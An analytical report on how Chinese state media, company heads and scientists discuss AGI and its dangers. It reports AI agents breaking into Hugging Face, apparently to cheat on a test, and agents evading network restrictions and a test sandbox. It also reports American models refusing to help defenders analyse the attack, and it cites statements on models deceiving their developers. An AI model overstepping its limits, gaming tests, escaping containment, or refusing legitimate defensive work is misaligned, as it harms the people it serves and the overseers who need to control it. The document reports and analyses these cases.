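After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, the platform used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to examine the attack because leading American models had refused to help. Chinese state media could therefore report on both the American accident and the Chinese model's success.

*Global Times* covered the story in Chinese and English. The Chinese version below is taken from a report by Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), *環時：美國AI開源社區遭入侵 靠中國智譜GLM5.2大模型救場*, so some of the wording may be the Taiwanese editors'. The English version is Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*.

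| | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| What GLM-5.2 did | Helped Hugging Face successfully resolve the intrusion | Helped analyse data from the attack |
| Why American models refused | Rigid safety rules could not tell a victim from an attacker | Safety restrictions; could not tell a defender from an attacker |
| Main emphasis | OpenAI's models ran wild in order to cheat on a test | Barriers cannot solve global AI risks, but cooperation can |

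The English-language reporters make a smaller claim for the Chinese model in their article, though the headline still credits it with helping to "rein in" the agent. They also draw a diplomatic lesson, quoting experts about Western prejudice against Chinese AI and the value of openness. The difference fits state media's wider habit of stressing advantage to domestic readers and cooperation to foreign readers, but one pair of articles cannot show that editors planned it.

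Xinhua wrote that a Chinese open model had "saved the day" (救场) after the attack on Hugging Face, but ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the model mostly helped afterwards. It quotes Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who said the company had used the model to analyse the attack and had contained it "very quickly" as a result. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the investigators' reports, saw no evidence that open models had provided significant defence during the attack. State-led channels on the social network Weibo also promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control and Hugging Face turning to China. ChinaTalk warns against assuming that Beijing ordered this coverage, because Chinese outlets know that nationalism attracts readers.

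*Science and Technology Daily*, which the science ministry publishes, took a more sober tone. In a 29 August report based on the American investigations, it stressed that no person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and asked how to detect such behaviour in time. ChinaTalk found it remarkable that a state-directed outlet gave so much prominence to an incident that had little to do with China, but noted that the report did not discuss policy.

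The website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, went further on 24 July, eight days after the journal's essay on human control. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026) asks who should take the blame for AI that may get out of control. The byline may be a pen name. Zhong Yan compares the AI agents to a pupil who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers, then explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which consumes the Earth to do so.

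Zhong Yan warns that even if every sentence an AI writes is safe, hundreds or thousands of small steps towards a goal can add up to something its designers never imagined. This is a concern about alignment, though the essay does not use the word. Zhong Yan cites Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of AI escaping control completely, and Elon Musk's warning that AGI may no longer obey people. The essay also presents Yann LeCun's opposing view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines, but sides with those who regard the risk as real. It is much more specific than anything in Xi's speech a week earlier, but an essay on the journal's website is not a decision by the leadership.

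### The calls to slow down and GPT-6 Astra

By late August the state broadcaster's account Yuyuan Tantian had turned to Anthropic, the American company most associated with warnings about AI. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) contrasted Amodei's hope of a "stunningly beautiful" future with his company's reputation for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". It also repeated an accusation by China's industry ministry that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had sent users' locations and identity data abroad without their consent.

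On 12 September Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. China's Foreign Ministry responded with a call for global governance. Zhu Youping of the State Information Center, a government research body, gave a fuller response to the outlet Sanlihe. HK01 quoted him at length in *Anthropic聯手OpenAI呼籲放慢AI發展*, noting that the views were not its own. Zhu thought the American companies were genuinely worried, because agents that plan and use tools fail less predictably than ordinary software. He also saw a commercial motive, since strict safety standards could keep out start-ups, which may not be able to pay for outside audits and constant monitoring as large companies can.

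Zhu's suspicion is reasonable, since established companies in many industries favour rules that only they can afford to follow. But the warnings could be true even if self-interest motivates them. Zhu's argument that open Chinese models are safer because outsiders can test them likewise serves Chinese companies' interests. TC260's framework expresses less confidence that open models are safe.

On 1 October People's Daily Online reposted a *Science and Technology Daily* article titled *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026), "With frequent loss-of-control incidents, does AI development need to slow down?" The article opens with OpenAI's decision to pause training after an agent got round its network restrictions. The headline's question is notable because Beijing has not joined the calls for a slowdown.

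OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in early September tested more directly how Chinese media treat AGI, because the company's president called it the moment AGI arrived. Zhou Longbin repeated this claim in *三大AI巨头齐呼刹车，令人不安的事情才刚刚开始* (2026), a commentary on the news portal of the broadcaster Phoenix. He wrote that Astra and Anthropic's newest model were a generation ahead of all others, and that it may be fatally arrogant to believe people can control AI forever. Xi had demanded such permanent control two months earlier. Phoenix is not a central state outlet, so the commentary shows only what a writer could publish in China at the time.

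### Recurring frames

State media most often present AI as a tool for development. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a *Global Times* feature, opens with Xi's question about living with machines that think. Its evidence of progress includes faster factory inspections, better medical records and a phone maker's "Robot Phone". Rong and Hu are the exception, since they deny that AGI is merely an enabling technology. Seven months after their article, the State Council used the same word for "enabling", 赋能, in its 2030 target for AI Plus.

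State media sometimes portray American companies as exaggerating AI's promise or its dangers to make money. Yuyuan Tantian, for example, writes that Anthropic is "selling a story" to investors before its stock market listing. But it also calls the company's technical strength astonishing, and reports that its models hold the top three places in a leading international ranking and that 39% of developers worldwide use Claude Code.

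State media usually frame stories about chips, market access or distillation around American hegemony. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, notes that state media increasingly present open-source models as an answer to an American "AI Iron Curtain". *Science and Technology Daily* could easily have framed the Hugging Face story this way in August, but it kept to the technical questions.

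State media come closest to foreign debates about AGI when they write about risks to all of humanity. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) begins with a British report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on American models, and discusses it alongside Xi's broader call for attention to risk. Zhong Yan also describes a danger to everyone, but partly blames America, arguing that its market-led approach pays too little attention to safety and citing the Hugging Face attack as proof. The following month, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a British test sandbox, which is hard to blame on American policy.

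## What Chinese researchers and company heads say about reaching AGI

Many Chinese company heads and scientists say openly that they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024, "Our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation, as Chan notes. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said his company originally aimed to explore "what AGI ultimately is". Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he wanted a moonshot mission to reach AGI. Some state-backed scientists have the same ambition. The best known is Zhu Songchun, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

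Liang's fullest account of his views is a transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors, which spread online against his wishes in July 2026. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates 13 of the questions and answers, and warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. The gist is probably genuine. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, the state-owned outlet Yicai reported it, and Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Liang had promised investors, in at least one meeting, to keep pursuing AGI and developing open models. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says the leak reportedly made him so angry that he paused a new funding round.

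The table compares these people's statements with the national documents. Tang Jie is a Tsinghua University professor and Zhipu's chief scientist.

| | What AGI is | Route | When | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National documents | No definition | "Explore development paths" | No date | No separate reason; AI in general is for growth and self-reliance |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | A system with human-like general cognitive abilities | Coding, raw data from the physical world, self-learning | No date, but a certainty | To free people from routine work |
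| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | No formal definition; should build its own successor | Models that keep learning | Gradually; no date | Worth pursuing for its own sake |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Machines that think like people | Larger models, plus memory and several senses | No date | A long-term project worth the effort |
| Zhu Songchun, Beijing institute | An agent that grows by learning tasks | A simulated or real body, small data | Claims a first example | National strategy |

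### What they mean by AGI

Wu gave the clearest definition of AGI in a speech in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* translates in full. He described it as "an intelligent system with human-like general cognitive abilities", the stronger of the two meanings of the Chinese term. Superintelligence, he said, comes after AGI and can improve itself. ChinaTalk (2025) called the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence.

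English versions make Wu sound slightly more certain than he was. Geopolitechs translates him as saying that AGI "now appears inevitable". But in the Chinese that Chan quotes, Wu said AGI had become a certainty "in the industry's view" (在行业看来), so he was partly reporting what others thought.

Wu's use of the term may also have shifted. In September he described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then acts on its own to help them, and finally surpasses them, and said the world was already in the middle stage. Six weeks later he repeated the scheme at a conference in Wuzhen, and zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, gives "artificial general intelligence" as the name of the middle stage. If both accounts are right, Wu thinks AGI is already here, which is hard to reconcile with his own definition. More likely, Wu or the reporter simplified the scheme.

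Liang did not define AGI in the published answers, beyond saying that it "is made up of many things". He said he hopes it will produce the next version of the model and, once it has a body, build the next robot. This would be easier to test than Wu's definition, because DeepSeek would know whether it still needed its researchers for this work.

Tang sets a low bar for superintelligence. At AGI-Next, a meeting that Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026, he reasoned that computers can store more than people, write more complex programs and search faster. Combining these abilities, he said, might produce "superintelligence", which would perhaps exceed people in certain areas. A chess program might already meet that standard, while Wu's AGI would not yet exist. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of the transcript.

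Zhu has a different idea of AGI. In an interview with the state broadcaster CGTN, which Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reproduces in part, he presented an AI agent called Tong Tong as "the first AGI agent". Its developers portray it as a little girl in a simulated world. It started in a small room with toys on a desk, and learned to pick them up and stack them. Zhu's team later gave it a flat with a washing machine, then parents, grandparents and a younger brother, then a kindergarten, and finally a town where it has to work out who is responsible for a problem.

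Tong Tong does household chores in a simulation, which is far from matching people at most cognitive tasks, so it is not AGI in Wu's sense. Zhu seems to mean that the agent learns in a general way, as a toddler does, whatever level it has reached. The 2023 *People's Daily* explainer similarly described general AI as able to learn one thing and infer others, as a person does.

Zhu also told CGTN that most people at companies who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and use the term for fundraising and attention. There is some truth in this. "Way to AGI", an online community that claims 8 million members, runs a collection of hundreds of documents. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* reports that only two of them discuss AGI as a concept. Much of the material teaches people to build and sell simple chatbots. So the number of Chinese websites or events with "AGI" in their names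 is a poor guide to how many people are trying to build it.

The charge is less convincing against Liang. He put up 40% of DeepSeek's first outside funding round of 50 billion yuan himself, according to The Low Down, and his managers told investors that research would come before quick profits. Zhu also has an interest, because his institute depends on persuading officials that its approach is the real path to AGI.

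### Which route to take

Most of these speakers start from large language models but think reaching AGI will take something more. Liang told investors that he saw no limit to improving language models by making them larger, but he thinks they still lack continual learning. Today's models learn very little after training ends, so an agent that works in an office for a month does not gain experience as a new employee would. Liang admitted that nobody in the world had found a method that really works.

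Liang still wants to solve continual learning before anything else, because a model that keeps learning would speed up DeepSeek's own research. The company therefore aims first to build models its own staff find useful, starting with agents that write code, so that each model helps build the next. Liang was quite certain that "we need AI to help us build AGI", though for now AI works only alongside people. He expects DeepSeek to end up in robotics, since people's physical needs require machines with bodies, but he considers world models irrelevant to reaching higher levels of intelligence.

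Wu also calls coding a necessary step towards AGI, because an agent that can write software can take on long and complex tasks. He thinks that to surpass people, AI needs raw data from the physical world instead of people's summaries of it. For example, he said, a car company might plan next year's model from customer surveys, but an AI with access to all the data from the cars might design a far better one. In his final stage, models would build their own training systems and upgrade their own architecture.

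Tang compares the development of models to that of a child, who memorises first and reasons later. He wants to give models long-term memory and the ability to combine sight, sound and touch, and he thinks self-awareness is possible and worth exploring. He plans to keep enlarging models but questions how long this will be worthwhile. He says training data may have grown from 10 to 30 terabytes and could reach 100, but the cost might exceed the benefit. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, is also betting on models that handle several kinds of input.

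Zhu and his colleagues rely least on scale. Their slogan is "small data, big tasks", and they think an AI must learn by acting in an environment. Scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences take a middle course, using a large model but wanting it to keep evolving in the real world. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) argue in *Wuhan's AI Development* that these alternatives may give China routes to AGI other than competing for data and chips. A shortage of chips may also have contributed to the variety, by giving researchers more reason to look for methods that need less computing.

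The disagreement may help explain why the 15th Five-Year Plan mentions "paths" without choosing one. Planners who consulted these people would have heard several incompatible answers. Official documents support robots, brain-inspired AI and several technical approaches at once. In December 2026 an industry ministry official was still promising early work on world models, which Liang had left out of his main line of research.

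Officials and company heads differ more sharply over AI that improves itself. Liang sees it as the fastest way to AGI, and Wu said that once AI crosses this "singularity", humanity will in effect press the accelerator. The standards committee TC260 wrote in September 2026 that the speed and direction of such self-improvement might go beyond what humans can foresee.

### No dates, and doubts about catching up

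None of these speakers named a year for AGI. Chan contrasts this with Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Wu did give a date for energy use in his speech, saying he expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

Several of them also expect AGI to arrive without a dramatic moment. Liang told investors that there would be "no critical point", though progress could become non-linear as AI speeds up research. At AGI-Next, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads AI research at Tencent, said that AI had already begun to improve itself gradually. As an example, he said that Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, had written 95% of the code for its own project. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models,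 said that even ChatGPT looked like linear growth to people in the field. He thought a breakthrough in AI memory was at least a year away.

Yao is also one of Chan's two sources for the view that China can quickly catch up if America reaches AGI first. The other is Yang Qiang, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who pointed out that the internet began in the United States but China soon led in consumer applications such as WeChat. Yao's claim was narrower than Chan's quotation suggests. In the ChinaTalk transcript, he says Chinese teams do very well once somebody has proved a method, but China may lack people willing to take very risky bets. He gives long-term memory and continual learning as examples of problems that people in China avoid. Liang considers continual learning the key to AGI. When the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead the next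 change of approach, Yao named OpenAI.

Tang was blunter, telling the audience that some people might think Chinese models had overtaken American ones, but that the gap "might still be widening". Chinese developers publish their models while American developers mostly keep theirs closed, so comparisons of open models make China look stronger than it is. Caixin Global's *AI industry at a turning point as chatbots hit their limits* (2026) reported the same warning from the meeting. Tang had just taken Zhipu public, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, so he had little to gain from criticizing his own industry.

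Lin put the difference in computing power at 10 to 100 times. He said American companies devote a huge amount of their computing power to the next generation of research, while Alibaba uses most of its own to serve existing customers. In July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* still found that Chinese developers trained their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, accessed through partners abroad. Washington restricted that kind of remote access four months later, so these remarks may understate the difficulty.

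Liang does not seem to think China has to lead. On ChinaTalk's reading of the minutes, he expects America to stay ahead in capability for now while China supplies the world with cheap AI, as it did with manufactured goods. Yet he accepts the main premise behind American fears of a decisive lead, that AI will speed up AI research. He told investors that rival developers in China differ only in time and cost, and he may think the same of countries. ChinaTalk remarks that a follower has an interest in hoping the race is far from over.

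These are the views of a few prominent people, most of whom had investors or customers to consider, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary Chinese researchers expect. A survey that asked a broad sample of researchers the same question would be better evidence on timing than speeches.

### Why anyone should want it

Officials justify AI by what it can do for growth, industry and self-reliance, and they do not give AGI a separate purpose. Company heads do say what AGI is for, but they seldom mention China. Wu said that the goal of AGI is to free people from 80% of routine work, and that superintelligence could solve problems in medicine, energy and interstellar travel. TC260, by contrast, treats AI's effect on employment as a risk.

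Wu had a commercial interest in describing this future, because it gave customers who believed him good reason to sign contracts with Alibaba. In the same speech he predicted that only five or six giant cloud platforms would remain worldwide and that AI would replace energy as the most important commodity. He also said Alibaba would invest 380 billion yuan in AI infrastructure over three years.

Yang Zhilin gave a more philosophical reason for pursuing AGI at AGI-Next. He quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's model, to the effect that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. ChinaTalk interprets Liang's motive as a belief that the problem is inherently worth solving. When Liang spoke of a "historic mission", he was referring to breaking China's dependence on foreign chips.

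The audience affects how much Chinese companies talk about AGI. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports that panellists at Davos broadly agreed that China did not treat AI as a race centred on AGI, and presented AI as a way to make the whole economy more productive. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* lists Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, and a senior Tencent executive among the speakers at a Davos session on the subject. Both companies had also sent speakers to AGI-Next. The accounts given at the two events are compatible, since a company can pursue AGI while its government pursues adoption, but a foreign listener would get a very different idea of China depending on which one they heard.

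### Zhu Songchun's proposal and the state institutes

Zhu argues most clearly that AGI should be a national project. He is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets each March alongside the legislature. In March 2023 he proposed that China raise AGI to the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite, in order to seize the strategic high ground in technology and industry.

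Members of the conference may propose what they like, and the government does not have to act. The proposal is therefore evidence of what Zhu wanted. It also suggests that he did not think China already had such a programme, since he would then have had no need to ask for one.

Zhu has since argued, in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, that the competition is partly a struggle to control the narrative. He writes that international capital flows to the United States, where it pays for research and widens the technological gap. This explains his irritation with company talk of AGI. If investors accept the American account of what AGI is and how to build it, the money goes to large language models, and institutes like his seem unimportant.

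The state does support his work. In October 2022 his institute became the host of China's only national key laboratory of general AI, according to CSET, and it works closely with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Zhu is also chief scientist of a Peking University institute in Wuhan. His colleagues there are building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society that one of his laboratory heads says contains millions of people. Its developers want to use it to predict the effects of social policies, warn officials of problems early and monitor population flows in very large cities.

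Hannas and colleagues see Wuhan as a test bed for AGI and a step towards using it nationwide. They think AI will learn from the city's activity and improve until it becomes general. Local plans do mention AGI, and a 2021 project for "autonomously controllable AGI" (自主可控通用人工智能) ties it to the official demand for domestic technology. But the uses that Zhu's team describes would appeal even to a city government with no interest in AGI, so officials may be paying for better surveillance and planning while the scientists hope to reach AGI.

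The evidence for central funding is also weaker than Hannas and colleagues suggest. They write that the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, confirmed state backing for the simulator in January 2025. In the passage they quote, the foundation asks for realistic simulated scenes in which AI agents can interact, but it does not mention Wuhan or the simulator. The passage does come from the foundation's guide for AGI research, which shows that central research money is available for work under that name. Hannas and colleagues go further and call AGI a "national goal", but a research grant is weak evidence for that.

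CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, also discusses AGI explicitly in its January 2026 report on AI development. Chan cites the report as a sign that Beijing is not hiding the term. That is a fair inference, because a ministry's own researchers would be unlikely to write about a secret programme. But a CAICT report does not commit the ministry, and two months later the planners still only wanted to "explore" AGI.

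### The study of 850 papers

CSET's July 2023 study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, used scientific papers to examine whether Chinese scientists are working on AGI. The researchers first listed abilities that AI lacked and that brain science or better algorithms might supply, such as common sense, memory and planning. They turned these into a dozen categories with search terms in Chinese and English, and looked for papers from 2018 to 2022. Experts then judged which papers were relevant. The researchers used the best ones to find others, for example by searching for the same authors, and ended up with 850 papers.

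CSET found Chinese papers in every category, by more than 2,000 authors. Another 61 papers discussed AGI itself without addressing a particular technical problem. CSET concluded that Chinese claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. In its one-page summary, it makes the stronger claim that China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy".

The papers show that many Chinese scientists worked on problems connected with general intelligence, but a paper on computer vision or robot navigation does not show that its author was trying to build AGI, let alone that the government had told the author to. CSET left out thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars and acknowledges that its sample does not represent Chinese AI research as a whole, so the study can't show what share of that research is about AGI. CSET also did not run the same search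 on American or European papers, which would probably also have filled every category.

CSET also finds that five Beijing institutions, including Zhu's, account for 587 papers, or 70% of the total. That figure is almost certainly too high, because it is exactly the sum of the five institutions' separate totals, which counts a paper twice if its authors come from two of them. CSET says Zhu's institute works closely with two of the others. Beijing may well be the main centre, but by a smaller margin.

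The study's age is a bigger problem now. Its papers date on average from 2021, before ChatGPT, and generative models were not a particular focus. Liang did not found DeepSeek until 2023. The study is a useful record of what universities and state laboratories were doing before companies took the lead, but it contains very little about the people who now talk most about AGI.

### Contact and influence

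Researchers and company heads have many opportunities to speak to China's leaders, and evidence of their meetings is easy to find. Showing that they influenced the leaders would require evidence that an official decision or phrase changed after a meeting, and that other causes do not explain the change as well.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has had contact with officials. He attended an official symposium in January 2025, and Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reports that the organisers had invited him to give his opinions on government policy. The following month he attended a symposium chaired by Xi. The state broadcaster showed him briefly, but the official readout did not quote him, as The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) notes. Officials had obvious reasons to be seen with him, since DeepSeek had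 just drawn worldwide attention. The State Council's AI policy that August was about adoption and did not mention AGI, so if Liang argued for AGI in private, there is no sign of it in the text.

Premier Li Qiang met Yan Junjie, the head of MiniMax, in early 2026, a few weeks after the company listed in Hong Kong. The Five-Year Plan mentioned general AI about two months later. This timing is weak evidence of Yan's influence, because the Party had settled the plan's broad outline by then and Yan was one of many company heads.

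Politburo lecturers have had the most direct access to China's leaders, who have heard from at least two people close to research on general AI, Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning. CSET's study ranks Gao, who once briefed Xi, high among authors and Zheng's university, Xi'an Jiaotong, high among institutions. But officials revise a lecture beforehand to fit the session, and neither session's readout mentions general AI.

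Zhu's proposal is the best test of whether researchers influenced the leadership. Less than two months after he made it, the Politburo told officials to value the development of general AI. The timing and the term are consistent with his influence, but ChatGPT had appeared three months before the proposal and gave the leaders ample reason to take an interest on their own. They also did not adopt the distinctive part of Zhu's idea, a crash programme like the one that produced the bomb. In April 2025, Xi called for using the "new whole-nation system", the modern version of that mobilisation, for chips and basic software.

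Zhu's influence is easier to show in cities. Beijing's measures of May 2023 included embodied and brain-inspired routes to general AI, in line with Zhu's views, and the city was already funding his institute. In Wuhan he holds a senior post in the institute that is building the simulator. Hannas and colleagues think his influence on Chinese AI research "almost certainly" helped to turn the Wuhan project from an industrial scheme into a plan for running a city. They infer this from the order of events, but it is plausible because Zhu's team designed the system.

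In *Topology of "China AI"*, an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company tells Afra Wang that government policies come out of negotiation between interested groups, and that officials then provide a compromise direction. He describes CAICT as a body that organises cooperation between companies, sets standards and certifies products. If he is right, researchers and company heads may have much more influence on the details of policy, such as a technical standard or a list of supported projects, than on leaders' speeches.

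The state also has influence over the researchers. Zhu's institute depends on public support, and Fortune reports that DeepSeek's investors include the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of Beijing's main ways of supporting the industry. Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". He probably meant subsidies or a rescue, since a state fund already owned part of his company. ChinaTalk reports from the minutes that DeepSeek buys Huawei chips mainly to support a domestic supply of hardware, although its larger competitors need them more. In buying those chips, Liang, the founder who talks most about AGI, was already following the government's priorities.

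## What Chinese researchers say about the dangers, compared with officials

Some people who want to build AGI have also signed warnings about it. In March 2024 Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed a statement against AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed another warning that September. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who hopes his models will build their own successors, did not sign either one.

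Chinese officials now also warn of losing control of AI, as Xi did in July 2026. The scientists are more specific about how it could happen, and they ask governments for legal limits on developers that Beijing has not adopted.

### Five joint statements

Both warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and foreign scientists agree on a joint statement. Four people started the series in 2023: Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Zhang Ya-Qin, also of Tsinghua and a former president of Baidu; the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, led by Fynn Heide, organises the meetings. Heide also wrote the GovAI study of Beijing's interest in general AI.

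The names for the first four meetings in the table are from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Meeting | Danger the signatories stress | What they ask of governments | Some Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | AI that escapes human control | Rein in reckless competition; coordinate internationally on advanced AI | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi |
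| Beijing, March 2024 | Systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive | Prohibit systems that cross these red lines | Yao, Huang Tiejun, Zhang Peng |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of human control; malicious use | Emergency agreements and institutions; safety guarantees for advanced AI; money for safety and verification research | Yao, Zeng Yi, Tang Jie |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Models that deceive their developers | Mandatory safety evaluations; red lines that an international body helps to verify | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Wei Kai |
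| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state groups | Testing before release; legal thresholds for delaying it; screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

The 2023 signatories wrote that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reproduces a passage warning that even aligned AI "could destabilize or disempower existing institutions". Party officials may have liked this warning less than the first. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has a similar fear about China's political system, but he blames hostile forces that use AI.

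The scientists in Beijing agreed that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they said a catastrophe could happen "within our lifetimes". They presented the text to senior Chinese officials on the second day. IDAIS, the organiser, reports that the officials were enthusiastic, but the meeting with them was private and committed no one to anything.

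The Shanghai statement of 2025 says that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". It calls on governments to require evaluations, attempts by testers to break a model's safeguards, and monitoring before and after release. It also calls for "safe-by-design" systems, in which safety is part of the design from the start.

Of the 32 people on the Shanghai list, 15 worked in China or were, like the former diplomat Fu Ying, prominent in its policy circles. Two of them, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, came from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the meeting, which his laboratory helped host, but he is not on the list. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the first three statements, is not on it either. These absences are weak evidence of disagreement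 because they can have many other causes, such as scheduling conflicts.

The Shanghai text is probably not the first global call to keep AI aligned and under human control, although Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* describes it that way. The Oxford signatories had already warned of AI escaping control, and China had asked developers in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative to keep AI permanently under human control.

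### The London statement of 2026

The London signatories mostly wrote about people using AI to attack others. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries the full text in English and Chinese. The signatories expect groups with very little capacity to gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, and biological misuse to follow more slowly. They mention loss of control once, as one of the later risks, and say the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning of those risks.

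The signatories want governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. They want a "legal compact" to set these thresholds because they do not trust voluntary promises alone. They also want leading AI countries to be able to run their own tests, so that developers are not the only judges of their products. They say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

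The two language versions differ on the scale of the danger. In the English version, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命). The difference is probably a translation error, because Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands and translators often miscount.

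The statement is hardest to reconcile with Chinese policy on open models. The signatories consider delay especially important for models that anyone can download, because their release is irreversible. As a partial remedy, they want developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the statement three months before Xi asked the world to encourage open source. Beijing tightened its export controls on AI in the autumn, but according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, this was "not the end of open weight".

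### Open letters and other joint texts

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, urged the United Nations to set binding thresholds for AI development. Xiaomeng Lu writes in DigiChina's forum that more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state signed it.

A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement whose signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Chinese officials have not proposed anything similar. The ban would rule out the final stage of AI development that Eddie Wu of Alibaba described to his customers.

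Zeng Yi had signed similar letters before, including the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him telling the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction in the short or long term. He has also said that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, chose the memo's quotations to show that China would cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample of Chinese opinion.

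Other joint texts do not discuss AGI. In February 2026 NTI and CACDA (2026), an American foundation and a Chinese arms-control association, called for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing modern biology and for joint work on the risks where AI and the life sciences meet. Chinese experts also contribute to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs. Its contributors include Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI.

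### Doubters and people with other worries

CAICT takes the danger of AGI less seriously than its two signatories might suggest. In a November 2025 safety report, it ranked risks by potential harm, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over AGI "medium-low priority" because this would be extremely serious but is unlikely soon. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, which summarises the report, adds that CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

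Ranking a danger low until the technology matures is a reasonable way to divide a regulator's time, but it depends on people being able to prepare quickly once it does. The scientists who signed the IDAIS statements doubt that they can. The London signatories wrote that preparing before a capability emerges "must now be the default posture".

Some scientists, of whom Zhu Songchun is the best known, doubt that today's models will lead to AGI. They have less reason to fear the next large language model, but their doubt does not make AGI safer if another method produces it. Zeng Yi's laboratory works on brain-inspired AI, an alternative to enlarging language models, and he is among the most worried scientists in China.

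Other researchers worry more about job losses than about extinction. Better alignment would not address the losses the DeepSeek researcher warned about, because a system can put people out of work while doing what its owner wants.

Alvin Wang Graylin, who reported on the 2026 World AI Conference for Asia Society, found loss of control largely absent from Chinese developers' priorities and wrote that they generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Several people told him that American chip controls worsen the problem because laboratories short of computing power skimp on testing. They have an obvious interest in making that argument, but it may be partly true, since testing does use computing power.

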